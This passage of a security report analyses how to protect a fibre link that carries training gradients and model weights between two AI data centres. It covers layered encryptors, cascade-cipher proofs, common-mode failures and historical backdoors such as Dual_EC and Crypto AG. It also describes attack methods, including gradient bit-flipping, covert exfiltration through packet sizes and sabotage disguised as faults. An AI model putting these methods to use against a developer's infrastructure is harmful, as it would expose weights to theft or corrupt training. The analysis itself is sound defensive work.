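That is a single example, but it suggests that the weights of a leading model need strong secrecy for perhaps one to three years, while the names of a country's spies may need it for fifty. A model that can automate AI research might be most valuable in its first few months, when it gives its owner the biggest lead. If weights are sent in 2027, a key stolen in 2028 could therefore be disastrous, but a quantum computer that arrives in the 2040s is only a small threat to them.

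Some of the value of a model's weights lasts longer. A military may keep using an old model for years, which would give an enemy with the weights time to search them for weaknesses. Those weaknesses may also carry over to later models from the same developer.

### Why tampering usually ends as an outage

Copying the data is passive. Most of the light continues to the second site, and nothing in the data there shows that it was copied. To alter the data, an attacker has to put equipment in the path, block the original signal and transmit a changed one.

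Encryption alone does not stop an attacker from altering the data. With some widely used methods, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data. If a gradient value of 0.01 is stored in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, flipping its sign bit changes it to −0.01, and flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to about 3 × 10³⁶. If the gradients always cross the link in the same order, the attacker might be able to choose which weights to disturb without being able to read the data.

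Authenticated encryption closes this gap. The sending device uses a secret key to calculate a short tag, typically 128 bits long, from each message and its sequence number. The receiving device repeats the calculation and discards the message if the tags differ. An attacker without the key has to guess the tag, and a random guess at 128 bits is right about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. The receiving device can also use the sequence number to detect old messages that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

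An attacker can still damage, delay or block messages. The sites then have to resend them, which slows the run, and a sustained attack makes the link unusable. A slow or unusable link is still much better for the developer than weeks of training on false gradients. The SL5 draft requires the encryptors to detect changes, but some very fast devices can save capacity by running without the authentication tags that do this, so buyers need to check that theirs use them.

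A valid tag shows only that a message has not changed since it left the sending encryptor. An attacker who controls a computer at the sending site, or has compromised the encryptor itself, can send false gradients with valid tags.

### Cutting the cable

The best recent evidence of deliberate cable-cutting involves undersea cables. On 5 November 2026, a Finnish court sent two men from the cargo ship Fitburg to prison for damaging two telecom cables in the Gulf of Finland, which it treated as aggravated sabotage (gCaptain, *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member*, 2026). The Russian captain received three years and six months, and a crew member from Azerbaijan received two years and ten months (Euronews, *Finnish court jails Russian captain over Baltic Sea cable sabotage*, 2026).

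According to Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026), the court found that on 31 December 2025 the Fitburg had dragged its anchor chain along the seabed for about 130 km, over nine cables and a gas pipeline. The anchor's locking mechanism worked, and the anchor was up when the ship left St Petersburg the day before. According to Perälä's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista* (2026), the court also found that the anchor went down in Russian territorial waters. These facts are hard to reconcile with an accident. Even so, it is much harder to prove that a government told two sailors to do this than to prove that they acted deliberately.

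MarineLink's *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026) cites a count of at least 11 Baltic subsea cables damaged or cut between October 2023 and the end of 2025. Some of these may have been accidents. The article also cites two anonymous Western officials who said that Britain, Norway and the United States interrupted a Russian exercise near the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard in spring 2026. Russian submersibles were practising with a device meant to disable cables without leaving traces. They damaged no cables, and the Kremlin consistently denies sabotage in NATO countries.

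Microsoft's link runs over land, where an attacker needs only a vehicle and cutting tools to cut it. In April 2022 saboteurs cut long-distance fibre at several places around Paris on the same night, disrupting internet service in multiple French cities. No government has publicly blamed a state for the cuts. A backup route may not keep a link running through such an attack, because a group that can cut one cable can usually cut the backup too. Crews can often repair a cable on land within a day, whereas a break at sea may take weeks to repair.

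After a cut, both sites still have the same weights from the last completed step, and they can repeat the failed step once the link is restored. The cost is mainly idle hardware. Computing capacity at Microsoft's two Fairwater sites costs an estimated $21 million a day, so an eight-hour repair would waste about $7 million if no other job could use the hardware.

Short, repeated faults might suit a state better. If an attacker interrupted the link for one minute every hour, and each restart took another ten minutes, the run would lose 18 per cent of its time, which would cost the developer nearly $4 million a day. The developer's engineers could mistake the sabotage for a faulty amplifier and spend weeks looking for it.

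## How does an inline encryptor protect a link, and what does a second one add?

An inline encryptor makes the traffic on a link unreadable to anyone who taps the fibre, and discards packets that someone has altered or resent. No attacker can find a modern cipher's key by trying every possibility, so a state would look for a weakness in or around the device, such as a software bug, a key that is not really random, or a stolen certificate. A second encryptor with its own keys and a different design still protects the data if the first has such a weakness, unless both devices share it.

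### One packet from site A to site B

Suppose a computer at site A sends site B a packet of 9,000 bytes, enough for about 4,500 gradient values at 16 bits. A 2 TB gradient needs more than 200 million such packets. NIST's *Guide to IPsec VPNs* explains how a pair of encryptors would handle each packet using IPsec, the most common set of standards for encrypting traffic between networks.

Before any data crosses, the encryptors need a key that only they have. They can create one over the tapped fibre itself, using Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 2 and 29. Site A's encryptor generates a secret number, 5, and sends the remainder of 2⁵ divided by 29, which is 3. Site B's encryptor generates 8 and sends the remainder of 2⁸ divided by 29, which is 24. Each device then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and again takes the remainder.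 Both 24⁵ and 3⁸ leave 7, so the devices now share a number that never crossed the link.

An eavesdropper has seen only 2, 29, 3 and 24. With numbers this small, they could find the secrets by trial and error. Real devices use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent calculation on elliptic curves. No published method recovers secrets of the recommended size on an ordinary computer, though a large quantum computer could recover them.

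The key exchange does not verify who is at the other end. An attacker with equipment in an amplifier hut could set up one key with site A and another with site B, then decrypt and re-encrypt all traffic between them. To prevent this, each encryptor signs the exchange with a private key stored in the device. The other encryptor checks the signature using a certificate, a signed file issued by a certificate authority that links a public key to a particular device. Anyone who steals a device's private key, or gets the certificate authority to issue a false certificate, can impersonate a site.

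The encryptors calculate session keys from the shared secret. They typically replace these keys about once an hour and wipe the old ones. If they also run a new Diffie–Hellman exchange each time, someone who seizes an encryptor next month cannot use its contents to decrypt traffic recorded today.

The encryptor at site A can now encrypt the packet, commonly with AES-256, the Advanced Encryption Standard with a 256-bit key, in a mode called GCM. The device runs AES on a counter that never repeats, which produces random-looking bits called the keystream. Wherever the keystream has a 1, the device flips the corresponding bit of the data. If the data is 1011 and the keystream is 0110, the ciphertext is 1101. The encryptor at site B produces the same keystream and flips the same bits back.

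An attacker who could test a billion billion keys per second would need about 10⁵¹ years, on average, to find the right one. But if a counter value repeated under the same key, an attacker could bypass this protection without finding the key. The two packets encrypted with that value would have the same keystream, and combining their ciphertexts would cancel it out and leave the difference between the original packets. In GCM, a repeat can also let an attacker forge valid packets. NIST prohibits operators from typing in a fixed encryption key and leaving it there, because the devices might reuse counter values under that key.

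GCM also calculates the authentication tag, which covers the encrypted data and a short header containing the session key's identifier and a packet counter. In tunnel mode, the usual arrangement for linking two sites, the encryptor encrypts the original packet's addresses along with its contents, then adds the addresses of the two encryptors. All this adds about 55 bytes, or 0.6 per cent of a 9,000-byte packet.

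The encryptor at site B uses the header to find the right key and checks that the packet's number is new, to catch resent packets. Packets can arrive slightly out of order, so the device accepts any unused number within a sliding window and drops the rest. It then verifies the tag, decrypts the packet and forwards it.

Fast links use up packet numbers quickly. NIST calculates that a link carrying 100 gigabits per second can send about 150 million small packets a second, which would exhaust a 32-bit counter in 30 seconds. With 9,000-byte packets at 800 gigabits per second, the counter would last about six minutes. Devices on such links therefore use 64-bit counters. The version of the standard that introduced these counters (Kent, 2005) also includes "limited traffic flow confidentiality", which uses padding and dummy packets to disguise how much real data is moving.

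None of this protects the data inside the encryptors or between them and the training machines, where it is unencrypted. NIST lists implementation flaws, poor random numbers and stolen keys among the remaining risks.

### Which layer of the network to encrypt

IPsec works at the level of internet addresses. Operators can also use a standard called MACsec to encrypt Ethernet frames, which carry packets between neighbouring devices, or they can encrypt the whole optical channel in the equipment that drives the laser. Encrypting closer to the fibre hides more from an eavesdropper but leaves fewer ways to route the traffic.

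| Encryption layer | What a tap on the fibre still shows | Where equipment must decrypt the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Optical channel | That the channel exists, and its constant speed | Wherever equipment unpacks the channel; on dark fibre, normally only at the two sites |
| Ethernet (MACsec) | Hardware addresses, and the size and timing of each frame | At each device that terminates a MACsec connection; on dark fibre, only at the two sites |
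| IP (IPsec) | The encryptors' internet addresses, and the size and timing of each packet | Only at the far encryptor, however many routers are in between |

Encrypting the whole optical channel doesn't require keys in the huts along the route, because the amplifiers there only strengthen the light.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* describes a weakness of MACsec inside data centres. Each device along the path decrypts the traffic before passing it on, so the operator has to trust all of them. The article promotes products from Rambus, which sells both MACsec and IPsec technology, but the limitation is real. It matters much less on dark fibre, where the next Ethernet device after the encryptor in Wisconsin can be the encryptor in Atlanta. NIST considers this kind of encryption relatively simple to implement and suited to a dedicated circuit between two buildings,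 which fairly describes a training link.

The main advantage of IPsec is that if a cable breaks, a developer can move the traffic to a channel leased from a carrier, or even to the public internet, without letting anyone along the new route decrypt it. IPsec can also hide packet sizes by padding every packet to the maximum length. This would waste little capacity during a gradient exchange, since most of the packets are already full. Hiding the timing uses more capacity, because the encryptors have to send dummy packets whenever the training machines aren't sending data.

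### The NSA's design for two layers

The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme lets government organisations protect classified information with commercial products instead of purpose-built Type 1 equipment. Its guiding principle, according to Dunker and Green's NSA briefing *Commercial Solutions for Classified*, is that commercial products can protect this information if the operator configures and layers them properly.

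The agency publishes a design, called a capability package, for each common situation. The one for links between sites is the Multi-Site Connectivity Capability Package, and NSA's *Capability Packages* lists its current version as 1.3.0, dated 27 March 2026. The agency has worked on this design since at least 2012, when it published an early version, the *Multi-Site Virtual Private Network Capability Package*.

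The package has two encrypted tunnels, one inside the other. The gradient packet starts on the **red network**, where data is unencrypted. The inner encryptor encrypts it and passes it to the **gray network**, a short stretch of cable and equipment within the site. The outer encryptor encrypts the whole packet again, including the addresses and tag the inner one added, and sends it onto the **black network**, which here is the long-distance fibre. At the other site, the outer encryptor removes the outer layer of encryption and the inner encryptor removes the inner layer.

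An attacker on the fibre must first get past the outer encryptor. If they take control of it, they reach the gray network, where the data still has one layer of encryption. From there they can send crafted traffic to the inner encryptor, which they could not reach directly before. The operator has a chance to detect them at this stage because little besides encrypted and management traffic belongs on the gray network.

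If the attacker instead compromises only the inner encryptor, perhaps before delivery, the outer one still encrypts everything that leaves. The attacker might still leak some data by varying packet sizes, for example by sending a slightly shorter packet for a 0 and a slightly longer one for a 1. Ordinary IPsec or MACsec in the outer encryptor would leave that difference visible. At 11 million packets per second, one bit per packet comes to about 120 gigabytes a day. That is a tiny fraction of the gradient traffic, but more than enough to leak source code. It would also be enough to leak 2 TB of weights in 17 days, if the device could store them in the meantime. An outer encryptor that makes all packets the same size would prevent this, as would one that encrypts the whole optical channel.

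The package allows IPsec or MACsec for either tunnel, which gives four combinations:

| Inner tunnel | Outer tunnel | What the link between the sites must provide |
|---|---|---|
| IPsec | IPsec | Any network that carries internet traffic |
| IPsec | MACsec | An Ethernet connection, such as one over dark fibre |
| MACsec | MACsec | An Ethernet connection that carries both layers unchanged |
| MACsec | IPsec | Any network that carries internet traffic, if equipment first wraps the Ethernet frames in packets |

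For a training link on dark fibre, IPsec inside MACsec looks like the best of these. Two IPsec devices from different companies have to process the same complicated messages when they set up keys, so a flaw in the protocol could affect both, whereas MACsec uses different messages. The combination is still far from completely diverse, because both layers would probably use AES in GCM mode.

The package also requires different people to administer the inner and outer encryptors, so one bribed or careless employee cannot misconfigure both layers. Where the tunnels use certificates, each has its own certificate authority, because an attacker who took over a shared one could impersonate the other site's encryptors in both tunnels.

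For the two devices, the NSA accepts products from different manufacturers as long as neither company is a subsidiary of the other. It also accepts two products from the same manufacturer if it has determined that they were implemented independently. Its packages have also ruled out running the same operating system on both devices, even in different versions. The SL5 draft's only condition is that the devices come from different companies, so it rules out two independently implemented products from one manufacturer but allows both devices to run the same operating system.

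Even with these precautions, the NSA considers Top Secret uses of the package case by case. Information is Top Secret under US rules if its disclosure could be expected to cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, and the weights of a model that could automate AI research might well meet that standard. The agency has therefore not said, at least in public, whether the package is generally adequate for data as valuable as SL5 is meant to protect. Its approval also doesn't extend to private developers who copy the design. According to the cover of the 2012 version, anyone using it outside national security systems and appropriate Defense Department systems did so at their own risk.

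### How much risk the second encryptor removes

A second encryptor helps because an attacker must defeat both. If an attacker has a chance *p* of defeating one and a chance *q* of defeating the other, and the two are independent, the chance of defeating both is *p* × *q*. Suppose, for illustration, that each encryptor has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year because of a flaw of its own. The chance that both fail is then 0.25 per cent, so a successful attack is 20 times less likely than with one encryptor.

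Now suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance of a problem that defeats both encryptors together. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. If its chance is *c*, the total becomes

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p* × *q*

which is 1 per cent plus 99 per cent of 0.25 per cent, or about 1.25 per cent. That is five times as high as before, and the shared problem accounts for four-fifths of it. The same invented numbers show what happens when the developer adds more encryptors, all subject to the shared problem:

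| Encryptors in series | Chance that all fail, without a shared problem | With a 1% chance of a shared problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 1.0006% |

A third encryptor reduces the risk from 1.25 to 1.01 per cent, and adding more cannot bring it below 1 per cent. With only two encryptors, halving the chance of a shared problem would reduce the risk to 0.75 per cent. The developer would therefore do better to spend money on making the two devices more different than on buying a third of the same kind. A third device at each end would also mean six devices on the link, any of which can stop it.

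The conclusion changes if the third encryptor does not have the problem that the other two share. The attacker would then have to either exploit the shared problem and separately break the third device, which has a 5 per cent chance of success, or break all three devices separately. The attacker's total chance of success would fall to about 0.06 per cent. A third encryptor is therefore worth having if its designers have avoided something specific that the other two have in common, such as a chip or a piece of software, though a different brand is weak evidence that they have.

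Two encryptors can fail together even if they have no part in common, because the same attacker is working on both. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of facing an exceptionally capable attacker, who would have a 41 per cent chance of defeating any given encryptor. Any other attacker would have a 1 per cent chance. On average, each encryptor still has a 5 per cent chance of failing. But the chance that both fail is 10 per cent of 41 per cent squared, plus a negligible amount for the weaker attacker, or about 1.7 per cent. This is nearly seven times the result of multiplying the averages. In this case a third encryptor helps considerably, reducing the risk to 0.7 per cent.

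SL5 assumes the exceptional attacker, so the relevant figure is closer to the 41 per cent than to the average. If two encryptors each fail 41 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, they fail together 17 per cent of the time. Nobody has published good estimates of the real chances, and they would be hard to obtain because an intelligence service that can break a commercial encryptor does not announce it. The calculation is still useful for deciding where to make the next improvement, but it cannot establish that a particular link is safe enough.

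### What cryptographers have proved about layered encryption

The probability calculation assumes that encrypting data twice cannot make it easier to read. This is false if the two keys are the same. With a cipher that flips bits according to a keystream, encrypting again with the same keystream flips those bits back and restores the original data.

Cryptographers call the combination a cascade when the two keys are independent, meaning that knowing one reveals nothing about the other. In 1985 Shimon Even and Oded Goldreich published a proof that a cascade is at least as hard to break as the strongest cipher in it. Maurer and Massey explain the reasoning in *Cascade Ciphers* (1993). Suppose someone had a program that could break the combination and wanted to break the outer cipher alone. They could choose a key for the inner cipher, use it to convert examples of the outer cipher's encryption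 into examples of the combination's, run the program, and convert its answer back. A program that breaks the combination can therefore be used to break the outer cipher, and a similar argument works for the inner one.

Maurer and Massey found that this proof depends on an unstated assumption that the attacker does not use knowledge of the usual patterns in the original data. Most successful past attacks on ciphers used such knowledge. A program that relied on it might fail in the argument above, because the converted examples would not have those patterns.

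A small counterexample uses four letters, of which the sender sends only A or B. Each cipher has two possible keys, chosen at random.

| Letter sent | Outer cipher alone | Inner cipher alone | Inner, then outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C or D, depending on the key | C with either key | A with either key |
| B | D or C, depending on the key | D with either key | B with either key |

The outer cipher alone is perfectly secure for this sender, because it turns each of A and B into C or D with equal probability. But the inner cipher always turns A into C and B into D, and the outer cipher always turns C back into A and D back into B, so the two together send the message unencrypted.

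Without the extra assumption, Maurer and Massey proved that a cascade is at least as hard to break as its *first* cipher, which on a network link is the one in the inner encryptor. If a second encryption made the data easier to read, an attacker who intercepted data encrypted only once could add the second encryption themselves, using a key of their own choosing. This argument requires the keys to be independent. If the outer key depended on the inner one, an attacker could not imitate the second encryption without already knowing something about the inner key.

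The stronger result also holds for ciphers that give the same output in either order, since each can then count as the first. These include ciphers that only flip bits according to a keystream, as the encryption part of GCM does. In a real tunnel, the outer encryptor also encrypts headers and tags that the inner one added, so the order of the devices matters. But the counterexample depends on an outer cipher that is secure for A and B and useless for C and D. Cryptographers design modern encryption to be secure whatever data goes into it, including the output of another cipher. If the outer encryption meets that standard, it hides the contents even when the inner encryption is worthless. In practice, two properly built layers should be at least as strong as the better one.

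Two layers of encryption may be only slightly stronger than the better layer alone. Gaži and Maurer note in *Cascade Encryption Revisited* that encrypting twice with the same cipher improves security only marginally, because of an attack called meet-in-the-middle. DES, for example, is an old cipher with 56-bit keys. An attacker who has a piece of data and its double encryption can encrypt the data under all 2⁵⁶ possible first keys and store the results. They then decrypt the ciphertext under all 2⁵⁶ possible second keys and look for a match. This takes about 2⁵⁷ operations, instead of the 2¹¹² needed to try every pair of keys, but it requires an enormous amount of storage.

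Longer cascades do help a cipher with short keys. *Security amplification by composition* contains the first proof that a cascade can be stronger than the cipher it uses. Gaži and Maurer later showed that triple encryption with an idealised cipher that has the key and block sizes of DES is secure against an attacker who makes up to about 2⁷⁸ queries to the cipher. Five layers raise the limit to about 2⁸³. This matters little for AES-256, because its 2²⁵⁶ keys are already far too many to search.

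Work on slightly defective ciphers gives a result closer to the *p* × *q* calculation. Cryptographers measure the defect by how much better than guessing an attacker can distinguish the cipher's output from that of a random shuffle. If this advantage is 5 per cent for each of two ciphers with independent keys, it is at most about 0.5 per cent for the cascade, twice the product of the two. *Computational Indistinguishability* shows that adding random offsets before and after the cascade achieves the best possible improvement. The weaknesses of independent layers therefore roughly multiply, at least for ciphers that fit the mathematical model.

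All these results assume that the keys are independent, which requires more than the keys being different. If both encryptors get their keys from the same management server, or use the same random number generator, someone who understands a fault in it may be able to calculate both keys. For the theorems to apply, the operator has to generate each layer's keys separately, with different equipment.

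When that condition is met, Maurer and Massey's result implies that a developer could buy the outer encryptor from a company that secretly works for the attacker, and the inner encryption would be no easier to break than if the outer device were not there. Even without that device, an attacker who tapped the fibre could do anything they liked to the inner ciphertext. However, the theorem is only about ciphers, and an encryptor is also a computer with network ports, software and an administrator. An attacker who controls the outer device can use it to send malformed packets to the inner encryptor for months, looking for a bug.

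## What could defeat both encryptors at once?

Two encryptors from different companies can fail together if both use the same mathematics, chip or software, or have the same administrator. An attacker can also bypass both by breaking into one of the sites, where the data is unencrypted. A third encryptor helps against only some of these attacks.

### Shared mathematics

An encryptor relies on key agreement, digital signatures and a bulk cipher that encrypts the data, nearly always AES. The signatures usually protect its firmware updates too. Suppliers build to the same standards, so two brands may well use the same methods for all three.

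| Part of the encryptor | Methods both devices may share | What an attacker who can break it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Key agreement | Diffie–Hellman on elliptic curves; newer devices add ML-KEM, a post-quantum method | The session keys and therefore the data, including traffic the attacker recorded earlier |
| Signatures | RSA or elliptic-curve signatures; newer devices add ML-DSA, a post-quantum method | The ability to impersonate a site from now on, and perhaps to install false firmware, but no old traffic |
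| Bulk cipher | AES-256 | The data, however the devices agreed on their keys |

If both layers use Diffie–Hellman on the same elliptic curve, a state that has learned to break it can remove both. It uses the outer encryptors' key exchange in its recorded traffic to calculate the session key and decrypt the outer layer. This exposes the inner encryptors' key exchange, which was sent through the outer tunnel, and the state breaks that too. The second encryptor only doubles the state's work, and a third would only triple it, which is hardly worth the expense.

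AES is the part least likely to fail. Cryptographers have publicly tried to break it since 1998, and the best general attacks on AES-256 are only a few times faster than trying every key. A developer who wanted a different cipher for the second layer would struggle to find a validated product that uses one, because NIST approves no other general-purpose cipher for new equipment.

### Anthropic's lattice results

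In late 2026, AI systems found weaknesses in the mathematics behind both older and newer public-key methods. The newer ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems seem hard even for a quantum computer. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that, for large enough lattices, solves some of these problems far faster than cryptographers had expected.

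A panel of outside cryptographers judged that this algorithm does not currently endanger the standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations (the observable universe has roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms). The algorithm's advantage appears as the blocks that make up a grid grow larger, but both standards fix the block size at 256 and gain strength by using more blocks. Older attacks on the standards would take far fewer operations, though they are also hopelessly impractical.

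The panel expects someone to improve the algorithm soon. It advises users to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, at the highest security level each application can support. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the company as saying the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", the kind that both standards use.

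### The unpublished discovery

Two days later the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA advised operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

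Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then confirmed that this discovery was separate from the lattice results. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms "currently in use", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needs a quantum computer. He said there was no immediate threat, and that he expected any use of the discovery to remain "the domain of national security". That offers little reassurance to a developer whose assumed attacker is an intelligence service.

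On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said these weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They are withholding their methods.

NIST (2026) had already said on 3 December that it was confident in its post-quantum standards, after assessing the results "reported by Anthropic". Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that this phrase probably refers only to the published lattice work. The assurance that the unpublished weaknesses do not affect the new standards therefore comes mainly from the companies that found those weaknesses, though the NSA's continued recommendation of the standards supports it.

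Officials have not said which algorithms are weak, how much an attack costs, or whether a foreign state already has it. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, notes that the NSA tells operators to check for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521 but still accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap. He concludes that 256-bit curves such as P-256 are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the agencies reported no leap in quantum hardware. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin reads the advisory in much the same way in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026).

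The list of suspect algorithms is weaker evidence than it looks. Matishak and Martin note that none of them had approval for national security systems, so the NSA may partly have been repeating its old rules. Soghoian relays two further hints. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was "broken", in the technical sense that an attack beats the expected security. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA is affected as well. A weakness in 256-bit curves is the most likely explanation, but it would be unwise to design a link on the assumption that RSA and the larger curves are safe.

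The bulk cipher, AES, is probably unaffected. All the official advice is to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which replaces key agreement and signatures but leaves AES in place, so it would not fix a flaw in AES.

### What a weak curve would mean for a training link

One discovery could break a smaller curve and leave a larger one secure. The best published attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on a 256-bit curve and about 2¹⁹² on a 384-bit curve. A hypothetical method that halved both exponents would break the smaller curve in 2⁶⁴ steps, which a rich state could manage. The larger curve would take 2⁹⁶ steps, about four billion times as many.

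The cost of each break would then matter a great deal. Suppose it is $1 million, and both layers of a link run a new key exchange every hour. That makes 1,440 exchanges in a 30-day month, so reading the whole month's gradients would cost $1.44 billion, more than the SL5 attacker's entire budget. But a full checkpoint crosses an 800-gigabit link in under two and a half minutes. To read it, the state would normally have to break only two exchanges, for $2 million. (Some attacks also get cheaper with repetition, because the attacker can reuse earlier work.)

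An attack that runs on ordinary computers would also let a state read stored traffic sooner, while the weights are still valuable. A developer that has sent checkpoints over a link with 256-bit elliptic curves in both layers should assume that a capable intelligence service may soon be able to read them.

FIPS 140-3 validation does not prevent both encryptors from using P-256, because NIST's approved methods include it. The NSA's own two-layer design follows a stricter list that excludes P-256.

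Changing the key agreement helps more here than adding a third device. One layer could use ML-KEM and the other P-384. Better still, each layer could use a hybrid, which combines the results of two different key agreements into one session key, so an attacker has to break both. CIRG recommends hybrids of methods with different mathematical foundations, and Valsorda reports that the NSA, which previously discouraged hybrids, now allows them. Couriers could instead deliver keys in advance, which would avoid public-key agreement. Signatures need the same attention, because good key agreement does not stop an attacker who can forge signatures.

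The history of official advice supports using different cryptographic methods together. According to SMBlog, the NSA urged everyone to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005. Ten years later, it told those who had not yet switched to save their money and wait for post-quantum methods. A developer who followed the 2005 advice in both layers might now have two weak layers, while one who kept RSA in the inner layer would probably still have one sound layer.

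Replacing the methods may mean replacing the hardware, since very fast encryptors do much of their processing in fixed circuits. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. That should make suitable encryptors easier to find. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own systems' migration forward by years, to the first half of 2027.

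### Predictable random numbers

If someone else can predict a device's secret numbers, they can work out its keys, however good its ciphers are. This happened to Juniper Networks, an American company whose firewalls many organisations used to link their offices.

Dual_EC is a random-number generator that NIST approved in 2006. It uses two fixed public values, P and Q, and holds a secret number that changes at every step. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose P and Q could have built in a shortcut.

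The real generator uses an elliptic curve, but the same trick works with remainders after division by 29. Suppose Q is 2, P is 8 and the generator's current secret is 5. It outputs the remainder of 2⁵, which is 3, and keeps the remainder of 8⁵, which is 27, as its next secret. With numbers of realistic size, an eavesdropper who saw the output could not work out the next secret. But the person who chose P and Q knows that 8 is 2³, so they can cube the output, 3, to get the next secret, 27. From then on they can calculate every number the generator will produce.

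Documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated in 2013 that the NSA had created the weakness, and NIST withdrew its support for the generator the next year. Juniper had used Dual_EC with its own value of Q, which someone secretly changed in Juniper's source code in 2012. Juniper had intended to scramble the output with a second generator, but a bug made the software skip that step. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues showed in 2016 that an eavesdropper who knew the relation between P and the new Q could decrypt a connection after seeing a single key exchange. Juniper didn't find the change until December 2015. Bloomberg later reported that Juniper's investigators had blamed hackers linked to the Chinese government.

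A second encryptor with its own generator would have kept the traffic secret for those three years, but one from another brand might not have if it used the same generator. RSA Security's BSAFE, a software library that other companies built into their products, also used Dual_EC by default. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default, though RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

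### Shared chips and hidden owners

Suppliers buy many of their parts from the same few manufacturers. In 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that security chips from the German company Infineon generated RSA keys with a hidden pattern. An attacker could calculate a 2,048-bit private key from the public key alone, for at most about $40,000 of rented computing. The chips were in login tokens, Estonian identity cards and laptops from several brands.

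A customer who had carefully chosen two brands could still have ended up with the flaw in both encryptors, and a third brand with the same chip would have been no better. The SL5 draft calls only for different companies, so a developer would also have to ask each supplier for a full list of its chips, software libraries and random-number sources. Lists with nothing important in common are much better evidence of independence than different brand names.

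Even a vendor's name can mislead buyers about who controls it. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970, hidden their ownership through a Liechtenstein law firm, and rigged the machines so that the agencies could read the messages. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

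A cautious government might have bought its second machine from Omnisec, a Swiss competitor. The Swiss broadcaster SRF reported in November 2020 that Omnisec had sold manipulated devices too. The NSA's condition is that neither supplier be a subsidiary of the other. It would not have exposed either arrangement, because applying it depends on knowing who owns the companies.

Crypto AG's owners could weaken its machines partly because many customers had to trust the company's proprietary algorithms. A modern buyer can check that an encryptor produces correct AES output by decrypting it with someone else's software. An encryptor with a rigged random-number generator would still pass this test, because it can encrypt correctly with a predictable key.

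### Break-ins through the network port

States regularly break into the security devices that organisations install. In June 2024 the Dutch government reported that a Chinese state campaign had compromised at least 20,000 FortiGate firewalls, made by the American company Fortinet, within a few months in 2022 and 2023. The attackers knew of the flaw they used at least two months before Fortinet announced it. On some devices, they installed software that survived restarts and firmware updates.

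In September 2025 CISA ordered US agencies to check their Cisco firewalls after attackers used previously unknown flaws to take control of them. Here too, the attackers' changes to the devices survived updates. In July 2026 the NSA and partner agencies issued an advisory on securing routers against Russian state-sponsored activity.

Most of these break-ins used features that a training link does not need, such as a login page for remote employees. An encryptor on dark fibre can accept connections only from its partner, but it still has to process whatever arrives on the fibre, including malformed key-exchange messages from an attacker who has cut into the line. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that researchers attribute to the NSA. One tool sent key-exchange messages to an old Cisco firewall and got back pieces of its memory, which could contain the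 device's VPN keys.

Extra layers help here if they run different software, because the attacker then needs a separate flaw for each device. But a well-funded intelligence service collects such flaws. The 2025 advisory on the Chinese hackers in carriers' networks lists flaws they had exploited in products from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. A developer that had bought from two of those companies would have satisfied the draft's rule but still faced an attacker who had exploited products from both.

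Validation is a poor guide to this risk. For a FIPS certificate, a laboratory checks that the module gives the correct outputs for known inputs, and that its design, source code and physical protections meet the standard's requirements. These tests can miss subtle faults, even in the cryptography. The Infineon chips had passed both FIPS evaluation and evaluation under Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products.

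A certificate also covers a particular version of the software. When a supplier publishes an urgent fix, the operator may have to choose between a validated version with a known vulnerability and a patched version that no certificate yet covers. On a training link, the patched version is almost always the better choice.

### Shared administrators and updates

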